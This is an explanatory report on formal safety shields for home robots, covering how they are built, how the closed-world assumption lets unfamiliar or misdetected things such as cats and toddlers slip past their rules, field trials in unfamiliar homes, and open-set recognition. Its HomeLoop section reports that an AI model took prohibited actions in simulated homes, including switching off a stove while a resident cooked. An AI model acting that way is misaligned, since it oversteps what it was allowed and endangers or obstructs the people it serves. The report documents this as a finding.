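# Closed-world assumptions in home-robot safety shields: unanticipated objects, people and situations

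## How a safety shield works and what it assumes about the world

A safety shield is software that sits between a robot's planner and its motors. The planner proposes an action, and the shield checks it against rules that engineers have written in a formal language. The shield blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a broken rule. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs and circuits behave as intended. Researchers have developed it mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, describes shielding as a way to enforce rules with provable safety while a system is running.

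Safety shields are useful for household robots because the robots' planners are increasingly large neural networks, which nobody can check line by line, and a shield makes that inspection unnecessary. Most later work builds on the construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Its guarantee depends very little on how the learning component works inside, so an engineer can prove properties of the combined network and shield without changing the network.

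However, the proof applies to a description of the home, and that description is limited to a fixed list of basic true-or-false statements and object classes that the rules can mention. Real homes contain things the list may leave out, such as cats, visitors' oxygen tubes and lamp cords looped around jugs. Shields usually handle such gaps with the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false.

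### From a sentence to an automaton

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, illustrate household safety with a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. A simple rule for such a robot needs two atomic propositions, the true-or-false statements from which engineers build rules. `holding_hot` is true when the robot is holding a hot drink, and `near_person` is true when a person is within one metre of it. The rule is:

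`G(holding_hot → ¬near_person)`

The notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of moments. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and G, for "globally", means "at every moment from now on". So the rule requires that at every moment, if the robot is holding a hot drink, no person is within a metre. LTL also has operators for "at the next moment", "eventually" and "until", which this rule doesn't use. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false, so the rule is broken only when the robot is holding a hot drink and a person is within a metre.

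Shields work with safety specifications, which are rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. "Never carry a hot drink close to a person" is a safety specification, but "eventually deliver the drink" is not, because the drink might still arrive however long the person has waited. Software can translate a safety specification into an automaton, a machine that is always in one of finitely many states and changes state based on what is true at each moment. The automaton for the hot-drink rule has two states, "fine so far" and "broken", and it moves permanently to "broken" the first time the robot carries a hot drink close to a person. Rules that depend on earlier events need more states. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to count the seconds since the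 last switch.

### The model and the game

An automaton on its own can detect a violation only after it has happened. To prevent one, engineers also give the shield a model of the environment that shows where each action can lead. The model can be crude, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do that bears on the rule. In the water tank example, the rule is that the tank must never overflow or run dry. The model specifies that the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and between zero and one litre a second flows out.

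The shield's designers then treat safety as a game between the environment and the robot (here, the valve controller). On each turn, the environment picks what happens next from everything the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the automaton ever reaches "broken". To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all the unbroken states and removes those from which the environment can force a loss on the next turn. It then removes the states from which the environment can force play into one already removed, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, and from any of them the controller can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does within the model.

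After that, the shield does little more than a lookup at runtime. It allows an action if every outcome the model permits lies in the winning region, and blocks it otherwise. The tank's game has 602 states, and its shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which six litres could flow in and none flow out. At 94 litres no limit has been broken yet, but the valve can no longer be opened safely. The shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under some behaviour the model permits.

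Engineers can put the shield before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement works even when the learner has finished training and follows a fixed policy, so it would suit a home robot whose planner comes ready-made from another company.

Many newer shields limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of forbidding it outright. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that blocks an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps exceeds a limit λ, even with the best possible choice of later actions. The paper proves that the chance of reaching an unsafe state in n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, provided that the robot starts out safe, perceives its state without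 error and never reaches a state where the shield allows no action. With λ at 1%, this bound rises to about 63% over 100 steps, though it is a worst case and the true rate may be far lower.

If the environment does something that the model rules out, the 2017 construction counts the play as a win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues sensibly argue that a controller only has to work in environments that conform to the model, and that without this clause the algorithm would have to guard against impossible events. The clause is harmless in a water tank but less so in a home, because the guarantee lapses as soon as the home departs from the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) turns the same condition into a definition, under which a shield guarantees an agent's safety only in a "compatible" environment, one that conforms to the assumptions in the shield's specification.

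### Labels, and where the closed world comes in

The automaton never reads the home directly. It reads a label, the set of propositions that count as true at that moment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a tutorial, gives the standard definition of the labelling function that produces it:

L: X → 2^AP

Here X is the set of states the robot can be in, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. The function gives each state a label, which is the subset of propositions that are true there. Every proposition outside the subset is false. Two propositions give four possible labels. The tutorial's example, a mobile robot in an office building, has eight propositions (including "kitchen", "lab", "wifi" and "charger"), so there are at most 256 labels.

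The rule does not distinguish between states with the same label. Under the hot-drink vocabulary, an empty hallway and a hallway with a sleeping cat in it have the same label, so a shield that works from those labels must allow the same actions in both, given the same history. A better way of solving the game would not change this, because the labelling removes the difference before the game begins.

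The rule that "every other proposition is false" is harmless in the mathematical definition, because L(x) contains, by stipulation, every proposition in AP that is true in state x. The closed-world problem starts when a robot has to work out the label from its sensors. *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that a robot in unfamiliar surroundings has to estimate the propositions' values because it doesn't have access to the true ones. If the robot's person detector finds nobody, the estimated label lacks `near_person`, and the automaton takes the proposition to be false even though the detector may have missed someone.

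Reiter (1977) named the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*, using an airline's records as the example. If no record shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. Listing every route a flight does not serve would be impractical, because negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. Reiter thought the assumption warranted in most applications but noted that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, supplied the matching rule of inference, which is to conclude "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. Under the open-world alternative, a statement without a proof is treated as unknown. In another of Reiter's examples, a school has four teachers, two of whom have no record of teaching student B. A query for teachers who do not teach B returns those two under the closed-world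 assumption, while it returns nobody under the open-world one.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast between closed-world and open-world assumptions to the home. If a sensor misses an object, a closed-world verifier wrongly treats the object as nonexistent. The paper's verifier checks a language model's household plans before the robot acts. It uses the open-world convention and can ask the user when a fact is unknown.

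Allowing a statement to be unknown is an improvement, but it only helps with statements already in the vocabulary. In Reiter's school example, both answers cover only the four teachers on file and omit a fifth who joined yesterday. Similarly, a shield could mark `near_person` as unknown if its designers gave it a third truth value, but it could not mark `near_cat` as unknown if its vocabulary has no such proposition.

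### One hot drink, three encounters

Suppose the robot is carrying a mug of tea along a hallway, and its planner proposes a step that would bring it within a metre of whatever is standing there. The shield computes the label the step would produce and checks it against the rule.

| In the hallway | Detector's output | Label after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | person | {holding_hot, near_person} | blocked |
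| A cat | no class that the rules use | {holding_hot} | allowed |
| A toddler | doll | {holding_hot} | allowed |

With the adult, both propositions are true, so the if-then statement is false and the step would put the automaton in the "broken" state. The shield blocks the step, and the robot waits or goes round.

With the cat, `holding_hot` is true and `near_person` is false, so the rule is satisfied. It makes no difference whether the detector misses the cat or labels it correctly, because no proposition uses the class "cat". With the toddler, the detector mistakes the child for a doll, and dolls do not count as people, so `near_person` stays false. In both cases the shield goes through the same steps as it would for an empty hallway.

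### What the guarantee still covers

The shield gives the same verdict for the cat and the toddler, but for different reasons, and the status of its guarantee differs between the two cases. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment behaves as the model allows, the sequence of labels and actions, (f(s₀), a₀)(f(s₁), a₁)…, always satisfies the rule, where s is the state, a the action and f the labelling function. The guarantee of safety is therefore relative to a model and a set of labels.

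The vocabulary has no term for the cat, but the label is correct because no person is near the robot. The rule holds in the actual hallway as well as on paper, and the theorem is true, but it does not cover cats. A more accurate person detector would not help, since the detector has made no mistake that matters to the rule. Tsai and colleagues describe the same gap from the designer's side, with a designer who meant the robot not to spill the drink on a person or an animal but wrote a rule that left out the dog. A cat can also break the model's assumptions. If it darts under the robot's base and the robot lurches in a way the model excludes, the game enters a state that the construction counts as already won.

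The robot's vocabulary includes a label that covers the toddler, near_person, but the robot has failed to apply it. The true label is {holding_hot, near_person} and the robot's estimate is {holding_hot}, so the estimate satisfies the rule even though the true label breaks it. The theorem still holds for the estimated labels, but it doesn't establish that the child is safe, because it assumes the labels are correct. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call the usual construction a perfect-perception shield, which maps the true state to the actions allowed in it. If the state is misclassified, the shield returns the actions that would be safe in some other situation.

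Scarbro and Mangal also offer a partial mathematical remedy for this. From labelled examples, they estimate how often the detector gives each output in each true state, with a confidence interval for each estimate. At runtime, the shield tracks all the beliefs about the true state that fit these intervals and the robot's observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is probably safe under every one of those beliefs. With high probability over the training data, if the true error rates lie within the intervals, every action the shield allows meets a stated safety bound over a limited number of steps. They tested the method on an aircraft-taxiing task and three other benchmarks, none of them domestic. The version with the full guarantee did not scale to the largest models.

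A shield of this kind could help the toddler, as long as the calibration data contain toddlers whom the detector took for dolls. It offers the cat nothing. The method spreads its belief over a finite list of states, and if no state on the list has a cat in it, no belief can put one there. (Open-set recognition, which tries to reject unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a known class, works on the perception side of the same problem.)

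Things can also go wrong when the robot identifies every object correctly. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher, close to the edge of the table. Even if the robot recognizes both objects and its arm keeps a proper distance from the pitcher, the cord drags the pitcher off the table. No rule prevents this because none covers how the two objects are connected.

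The hot-drink rule has a similar gap. Suppose the robot sets the mug down on the edge of a low table, next to a toddler it has correctly recognised. `holding_hot` becomes false, so the rule is satisfied automatically, even though the child can now reach the tea. As with the cat, the labels are right and the theorem holds. A longer list of object classes would not help, because somebody would still have to think of the relation between the mug and the child, define a proposition for it and write a rule that uses the proposition. The number of candidate relations grows fast. A room with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs, and more than one relation could matter within a pair. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) treats a more general form of the question and finds that the choice of atomic propositions affects which robot tasks can be specified at all, sometimes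 in counter-intuitive ways.

In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even a diligent expert could prevent much of this by writing better rules. Written specifications need an expert author and complete advance knowledge of the robot's surroundings, which they consider impractical in complex open-world settings. In their alternative, CORE, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and can reason about them) proposes the rules from the robot's camera images. Tsai and colleagues note that in 30 trials on a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials is a small number, but this is the pattern one would expect if enforcement in these systems is mature and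 scene description is still weak.

### Where household systems get their vocabulary and labels

The dependence is easy to see in research systems for the home. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early attempt to put linear temporal logic (LTL) constraints on robots that take their plans from a large language model. A person states the constraints in English, software translates each one into an LTL formula, and the person checks the results. The system combines the approved formulas into one and stores it as an automaton. As the robot works, a monitor tracks the truth values of the formula's propositions, prunes actions that would break a constraint, and prompts the language model to plan again.

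The human check is useful because translation from English into logic easily goes wrong. It can show that a formula matches its sentence, but not that the sentences cover what is in the house. Once the person has approved the formulas, the automaton can respond only to the propositions in them. The method also assumes that the truth values of those propositions are correct, as Tsai and colleagues note. In the experiments in VirtualHome, a simulated household, the simulator itself supplied those values.

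*SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of robots that run on such models, has an even more visible boundary. It expresses household safety requirements in temporal logic and checks them at three levels: the model's interpretation of the requirement, the plan it produces, and the plan's execution in a simulated home. The model's prompt contains a fixed list of ten states: closed, open, on, off, sitting, dirty, clean, lying, plugged in and plugged out. The list does not include "hot", so the rule about the tea would need a proposition from outside it.

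Newer benchmarks have larger vocabularies but the same basic arrangement. *MANIGUARD* (2026) fixes a finite set of propositions for each scene and defines all of them over the simulator's state. *SafeManip* (2026), which tests robot arms on manipulation tasks, uses 20 specifications over 52 propositions. Its monitor reads exact positions, contacts and collision shapes that the robot's controller never receives, and it takes each object's category from the simulator's records. It evaluates some propositions, including those about grasping and releasing, only over a set of objects inferred from the task: objects named in the task's success condition, whatever the robot is holding at the start, and graspable containers, trays and cookware. A phone on the counter that is unrelated to the task would fall outside that set.

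Giving the monitor access to the simulator's records is a reasonable design for a benchmark, since it tests whether a controller obeys the rules separately from whether it can see. With those records, the monitor never mistakes a toddler for a doll. The programmers also decide what the simulated kitchen contains, so a cat appears only if one of them has added it.

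## How often robots meet unfamiliar things in real homes

No published study seems to count how many things a home robot meets per hour of operation that its rules have no terms for, so the rate is still unknown. The closest evidence comes from trials in homes that were new to the robot. Researchers recorded how often the robot finished its task, sometimes why it failed, and occasionally how often a person took over. The results are much weaker evidence about safety than about performance, where they suggest that robots still have a lot of trouble in unfamiliar homes unless the task is narrow and they have been heavily trained for it.

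### Trials in unfamiliar homes

Four early trials differ mainly in how much help the robot got before testing. *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* (2019) describes a robot that learns a household task from a single lesson. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) introduces Dobb-E, which learns from short demonstrations in the new home. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) combines existing vision and grasping models into a system that picks up a named object and drops it somewhere else. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) tests models for five tasks without preparation on site.

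| Trial | New places | Preparation in each place | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* | 2 homes, 60 attempts | one lesson per task | 85% |
| *On Bringing Robots Home* | 10 homes, 109 tasks | about five minutes of demonstrations per task | 81% |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 homes, 171 attempts | a phone scan of the room | 58.5% |
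| *Robot Utility Models* | 25 environments, 5 tasks | none | 90% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the robots because the tasks differed. The 90% is for five fixed tasks, whereas the robot with the lowest score had to pick up whatever was lying around. Its success rate rose to 82.4% once the researchers cleared away clutter, reworded ambiguous requests and left out difficult objects, such as see-through or slippery ones.

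Success rates also vary widely between homes, which averages don't show. Dobb-E opened an air fryer in all ten attempts in one home and in none of ten in another, even though it had received demonstrations in both.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has since tested models that need no training in the new home. *π0.5* (2025) describes one that controlled wheeled, two-armed robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, with ten trials per task. The company gave credit for partial progress, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%.

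In a separate experiment in mock homes, the developers varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved as the number grew, and the model trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves. This is good evidence that varied training can make new homes much less of a problem. However, the model improved more slowly on kinds of object it had never seen than on new examples of familiar kinds, and unfamiliar drawer handles remained difficult.

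*π0.7* (2026) describes the company's newer model, which followed sequences of three to six instructions in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms and clearly outperformed its predecessors. The developers acknowledge that their training data are now so broad that it is hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is. The novelty of the rooms is similarly uncertain, because nearly everything in a kitchen the robot has never entered may be of a kind that appears many times in the training data. The company also ran these evaluations of its own models itself.

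A larger test from outside the company, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found worse performance. It ran 5,699 paired comparisons in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia as well as offices, food courts and factories. Local evaluators made up tasks from whatever objects were at hand, and none of the eight AI systems received training for those tasks. The systems included general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

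### What the failures were about

A robot can recognise a towel perfectly and still fail to fold it, so a low success rate doesn't measure how often robots meet unfamiliar things. Errors also compound across the stages of a task. Liu and colleagues point out that if each stage works 80% of the time, the whole task can succeed less than 60% of the time. With three independent stages the figure would be 51%, even if every object in the room were familiar.

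This breakdown of the causes of failure is the most useful one available. The leading cause, at 9.3%, was that the robot's memory of the room returned the wrong object. Difficult grasping positions accounted for 8.0% and hardware trouble for 7.5%. Many of the memory errors depended on wording, so the 9.3% is not the share of unrecognised objects. The system could not find a "green zandu balm", for example, but it found the same ointment when asked for a "green zandu balm container". It also confused objects that looked alike.

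All nine failures in the 2019 trial were perception errors in which the robot either misjudged the position of something it had to grasp or mistook one scene for another, for example by taking a partly open cabinet for a closed one. For a shield, these are errors in labelling things already in its vocabulary, as when a detector takes a toddler for a doll, rather than encounters with things the vocabulary lacks.

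These breakdowns would not show whether a robot had met the cat. Liu and colleagues chose 10 to 20 objects in each room, all small enough for the gripper, and recorded whether the robot could move them. If the robot had passed a sleeping pet or a visitor's oxygen tube on the way and still delivered the object, the trial would have counted as a success. The robot's map was also fixed after the first scan, so it did not include anyone who walked in later.

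### Robots that families use

Sunday, an American company, makes a home robot called Memo, whose first declared skill is folding laundry. In its *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026), Sunday reported that Memo successfully folded garments in 99.1% of 785 attempts in homes where it had not been trained. The company decided in advance to include T-shirts, trousers and other commonly folded items, but to exclude socks, bras, underwear and accessories. That is a fair way to define the task, but it removes some of the surprises in a real laundry basket.

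The same report shows how misleading tests on the developer's own premises can be. Sunday trained several versions of its model on different amounts of broad data, then gave them all the same final training. With no broad data, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% of the time with new rooms, garments and arrangements. With 12% of the broad data, its success rate in the new conditions was 90%, and with all of it, the rate was 100% in both conditions. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so even a 100% success rate is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

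In the autumn, Memo went to 20 households from the company's waiting list. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) gives the manufacturer's figures of 121 folding sessions, 1,860 garments and no hardware failures over several weeks. The robot worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time, and the average human intervention lasted less than three minutes.

The share of time operators were in control is a poor guide to how often something went wrong, but it allows a rough estimate. If Memo folded at the July test's average speed of about 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, the 1,860 garments took roughly 72 hours. Operators would then have been in control for about nine minutes, which is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar bedroom. That total means at least three takeovers, and more if most were short.

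It is hard to turn a takeover rate into a rate of unfamiliar encounters. Takeover counts combine different kinds of events, such as an operator freeing a tangled sleeve and an operator stopping the arm near a child. They can also miss the cases that the closed-world assumption hides, because a person or system has to notice a problem before an operator can step in.

Robot vacuums have spent far more time in homes than robot arms have. Cords, socks and pet waste are well-known obstacles for them, and some manufacturers sell models with cameras that recognise such things. But independent researchers can learn little from these machines. *On Bringing Robots Home* describes commercial robots such as iRobot's Roomba as closed-source and ill-suited to scientific inquiry. Even a manufacturer's logs would be incomplete, because a vacuum can record that it avoided a cord only if it has a class for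 cords. When it hits something it has no class for, the log may show only a bump.

### The long tail and the Good–Turing estimate

A few kinds of household object account for most encounters, while a great many kinds turn up once or twice, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In the Dobb-E task list, doors and drawers appear in home after home, but the list also includes a cat massager, a hammerhead shark (presumably a toy) and a category called "Random" that holds blinds, a kettle switch and a shower curtain. Even in Sunday's restricted laundry test, T-shirts made up 312 of the 785 attempts and sleeveless tops only seven. Researchers and companies chose these items for testing, so the lists probably understate the long tail of objects in real homes.

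The Good–Turing estimate gives a simple way to judge how much of the tail is still unseen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a robot has had N encounters, and N₁ kinds of thing have appeared exactly once, then

P(next encounter is a new kind) ≈ N₁/N

Suppose a robot has logged 1,000 encounters, and 60 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that its next encounter will be of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. Each of those 60 encounters would have been new to a robot that had logged only the other 999. If the next encounter is like the previous ones, it has about the same chance of being new.

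The result depends on what counts as a kind. In Sunday's test, each of the nine garment types appeared at least seven times, so N₁ is zero and the estimated chance of a new type is zero. This is because the test used nine broad types and a fixed scope, and it doesn't mean that laundry will contain nothing new. For a shield, it makes sense to define kinds by the differences that matter to safety. For example, a mug and a cup can be the same kind, but a mug of boiling water should be a separate one.

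N₁/N covers only kinds absent from the log, so it is also not quite the chance of meeting an out-of-vocabulary entity. Engineers may have left some logged kinds out of the shield's fixed vocabulary. A cat missing from that vocabulary stops counting as a new kind after it first appears in the log, but it is still out of vocabulary every time it crosses the hallway.

The estimate's most serious weakness is its assumption that the next encounter comes from the same source as the earlier ones, because a new home is a different source. For example, the 1,000 encounters might come from ten homes, 100 from each, and include 15 with a parrot that one family keeps. The parrot isn't among the 60 kinds seen once, so it counts as familiar, even though a robot that had been only in the other nine homes would never have encountered one.

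A better approach is to leave out one home at a time. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 encounters involved kinds found in only one of the ten homes. On average, then, 20% of the encounters in the home left out would involve kinds absent from the other nine. The robot's chance of meeting something new at its next encounter would be about 6% in the homes it already knows, but closer to 20% in an eleventh. These numbers are invented, but the gap can easily be that large, because the belongings in a home change little from day to day but differ from those in other homes.

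Even the 20% assumes that the eleventh home resembles the first ten. Families who join a waiting list for a robot may be unlike those who need one because of illness or old age, and whose homes may contain walking frames and oxygen tubes. (Statistical calibration with conformal prediction depends on a similar assumption.)

### Unfamiliar things and harm

Most unfamiliar things are harmless. Liu and colleagues' robot successfully moved a plush cactus, for example, and it would hardly matter if a shield had no class for plush cacti. An unfamiliar thing leads to harm only if the robot does something dangerous near it and nothing else, such as a force limit or a person's reflexes, prevents the injury.

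Suppose a robot has 50 encounters an hour and 6% of them, or three an hour, are with something new. If one in 10,000 of those new encounters led to an injury, there would be one injury about every 3,300 hours, or about one a year at nine hours of use a day. If one in a million did, there would be about one injury a century. Nobody has measured the proportion of new encounters that lead to injury, and it affects the result far more than whether 6% or 20% of encounters are new.

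Familiar things can also be dangerous. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested, in simulation, how well AI models direct a robot and a home's connected devices. One model, Gemma, passed 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task in ten additional homes, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main test house. A scripted program had completed all 174, so none was impossible. Gemma also took prohibited actions in 15 episodes, compared with none in the main run. In seven of the eight homes where the task involved a resident cooking, it switched off the stove while the resident was using it. Any list of household objects would include a stove, so a count of unfamiliar objects would have missed all seven cases.

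Success rates can also obscure unsafe behavior. In a part of *RoboColosseum* where each model had learned from 100 demonstrations of the task at the same site, evaluators stopped testing one model on a drawer after one trial and another on a microwave after nine, for safety reasons. The skipped trials counted as failures, so the drawer model got the same 0% score as a model that failed every trial harmlessly would have.

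### A log that would measure the rate

A study of out-of-vocabulary encounters would need a record that doesn't rely on the robot's own labels, such as video from a separate wide-angle camera, because the robot can't report a kind of thing it has no class for. Human annotators could watch a random sample of minutes and name every object, person and animal that came within, say, two metres of the robot. For each one, they would note whether the vocabulary had a suitable class and whether the robot had applied it. This would separate things missing from the vocabulary, such as the cat, from things the robot misidentified, such as the toddler. The annotators would also have to note dangerous relations between objects, such as the lamp cord around the jug.

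For each encounter, the log would then record what the robot did, how close it came, how hard it pushed if it made contact, and whether a person intervened and why, along with any near misses and injuries. Researchers would report the counts per hour of operation, separately for each home and for the first day and later weeks. Filming inside homes raises privacy problems, though Nguyen and colleagues already blur faces and remove identities from their recordings.

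Measuring harm this way would take a very long time. If harmful events occur independently and at a steady rate, and a robot runs for T hours without one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T per hour. Memo's estimated 72 hours, even with no harmful events, would therefore rule out only rates above about one every 24 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a harmful event, three times the free robot time that *RoboColosseum* has pledged to academic laboratories and partners.

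Counting unfamiliar things would take far fewer hours of robot operation. At three an hour, 100 hours would yield about 300 of them. Spreading those hours over 50 homes would give a better estimate than using them all in one, because the differences between homes are the main source of uncertainty.

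## Why perception networks confidently misname unfamiliar objects

A shield's labels come from a perception network, and most such networks can output only the classes they were trained on. When an unfamiliar object appears, the network usually either labels it as a familiar one, often with high confidence, or treats it as background. Researchers have developed several ways to make networks reject objects outside their training classes. The best methods do far better than chance but still miss a large share of unfamiliar objects.

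### How a sleeping cat becomes a cushion

An image classifier turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows. Its last layer uses the features to compute a score, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier has only three labels: cushion, mug and lamp. A picture of a sleeping cat produces logits of 4, 1 and 0 for them. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the classifier reports a cushion with 54.6/58.3, or 94%, confidence. It would report the same 94% for anything else with those logits, including a real cushion. The three probabilities have to sum to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "something else".

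Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the logits of the known classes. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class 94%, but so do logits of −6, −9 and −10, even though all three scores are very low. Confidence can even grow as an input moves away from the training examples. If the last layer only multiplies the features by fixed weights, doubling every feature turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into 8, 2 and 0, which raises the confidence to 99.7%.

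### Open-set recognition and open space

In a layer like this, the boundaries between classes are flat surfaces, and each class's region extends without limit. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary, so the classifier labels it a dog, although its features are far from those of any dog in the training data.

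The paper gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from classes that were absent from training. It calls the space far from all known examples "open space", and measures how much of it a classifier claims for a class:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball containing all the training examples of the class, and O is the open space inside it, meaning the part far from any of those examples. The ratio, called open-space risk, is the share of the volume assigned to the class that lies in open space. If the classifier labels 100 units of volume "dog" and two lie near a training example of a dog, the open-space risk is 98%.

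A classifier that recognised only near-copies of its training dogs would have very little open-space risk, but it would reject most real dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore choose the classifier that minimises R_O + λR_E, where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is, 1 − √(2T/(E + C)), where T is the number of classes in training, E is the number encountered in use, and C is the number the system has to identify. If a robot is trained on 20 classes, has to identify those 20, and encounters 1,000 in use, openness is about 80%.

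### Rules for rejecting an object

Nobody can compute the open-space integral for a modern network with thousands of features, so engineers compute a simpler score for each object and reject the object if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

The simplest rule rejects an object if its largest softmax probability, max p_k, is below a threshold such as 0.9. It fails whenever an unfamiliar object looks enough like a known one to score above the threshold. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) describes a detector that labeled a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) notes that "uncertain is not unknown", and a network can also be uncertain about a familiar object, such as a mug in a blurry image.

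A second rule skips softmax and rejects an object if its largest logit, max z_k, is too low. This keeps the overall level that softmax throws away, so it would separate logits of 4, 1 and 0 from −6, −9 and −10. However, raw scores also vary between classes and between images for reasons unrelated to novelty. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, compared the two rules on five classifiers that match images to class names. Maximum softmax did better than the largest raw similarity score on all five. (The paper also found that detectors prompted with text misname objects missing from their query set.)

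The energy score combines all the logits:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Familiar objects tend to have low energy, so the rule rejects objects with high energy. The logits 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −4.1, while −6, −9 and −10 give about 5.9. But if the cat and a real cushion have the same logits, no rule based on logits alone can tell them apart.

Distance rules go back to the features. The most common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an object's feature vector x is from the average μ_c of each known class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

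d² = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ records that normal variation. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, a point four units away along the first has d² = 16/4 = 4, while a point four units away along the second has d² = 16/1 = 16. The rule rejects objects with a large d². A related rule uses the distance to the nearest stored training examples.

How well a distance rule works depends heavily on the features it uses. A network trained only to separate cushions from mugs and lamps can do so without representing ears or fur, so the cat's features may end up close to a cushion's. Lee and colleagues found this effect when they computed the same distance at different layers of a detector. They scored separation on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 93.0 at the last general-purpose layer, but only 60 to 65 at two layers built for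 naming the known classes.

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an "unknown" class to the network's output after training. It works in four steps:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Fit a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples and their average.
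3. For a new object at distance d from a class's average, use the curve to estimate the probability that it is an outlier, w = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ are the fitted values.
4. For the top few classes, move a share w of each logit to the "unknown" class, and apply softmax to the new list.

If the cat's distance from the average cushion gives w = 0.9 and the other two logits stay the same, the cushion logit falls from 4 to 0.4 and "unknown" receives the other 3.6. (This leaves out an adjustment for each class's rank.) Softmax then gives "unknown" 88% and "cushion" about 4%. If the cat's logits had matched the usual pattern for a cushion, w would have been close to zero and "cushion" would have stayed the top class. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this weakness for close relatives of known classes, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark, and for small objects. They recommend keeping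 a threshold on uncertainty as well.

### What the scores mean over an hour

Researchers usually report two numbers for these rules. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ProtoGCD* (2025) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen familiar object gets a more "familiar" score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%. The second is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar objects that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar objects pass. A high FPR95 therefore means that the system misses many unfamiliar objects, not that it raises many false alarms.

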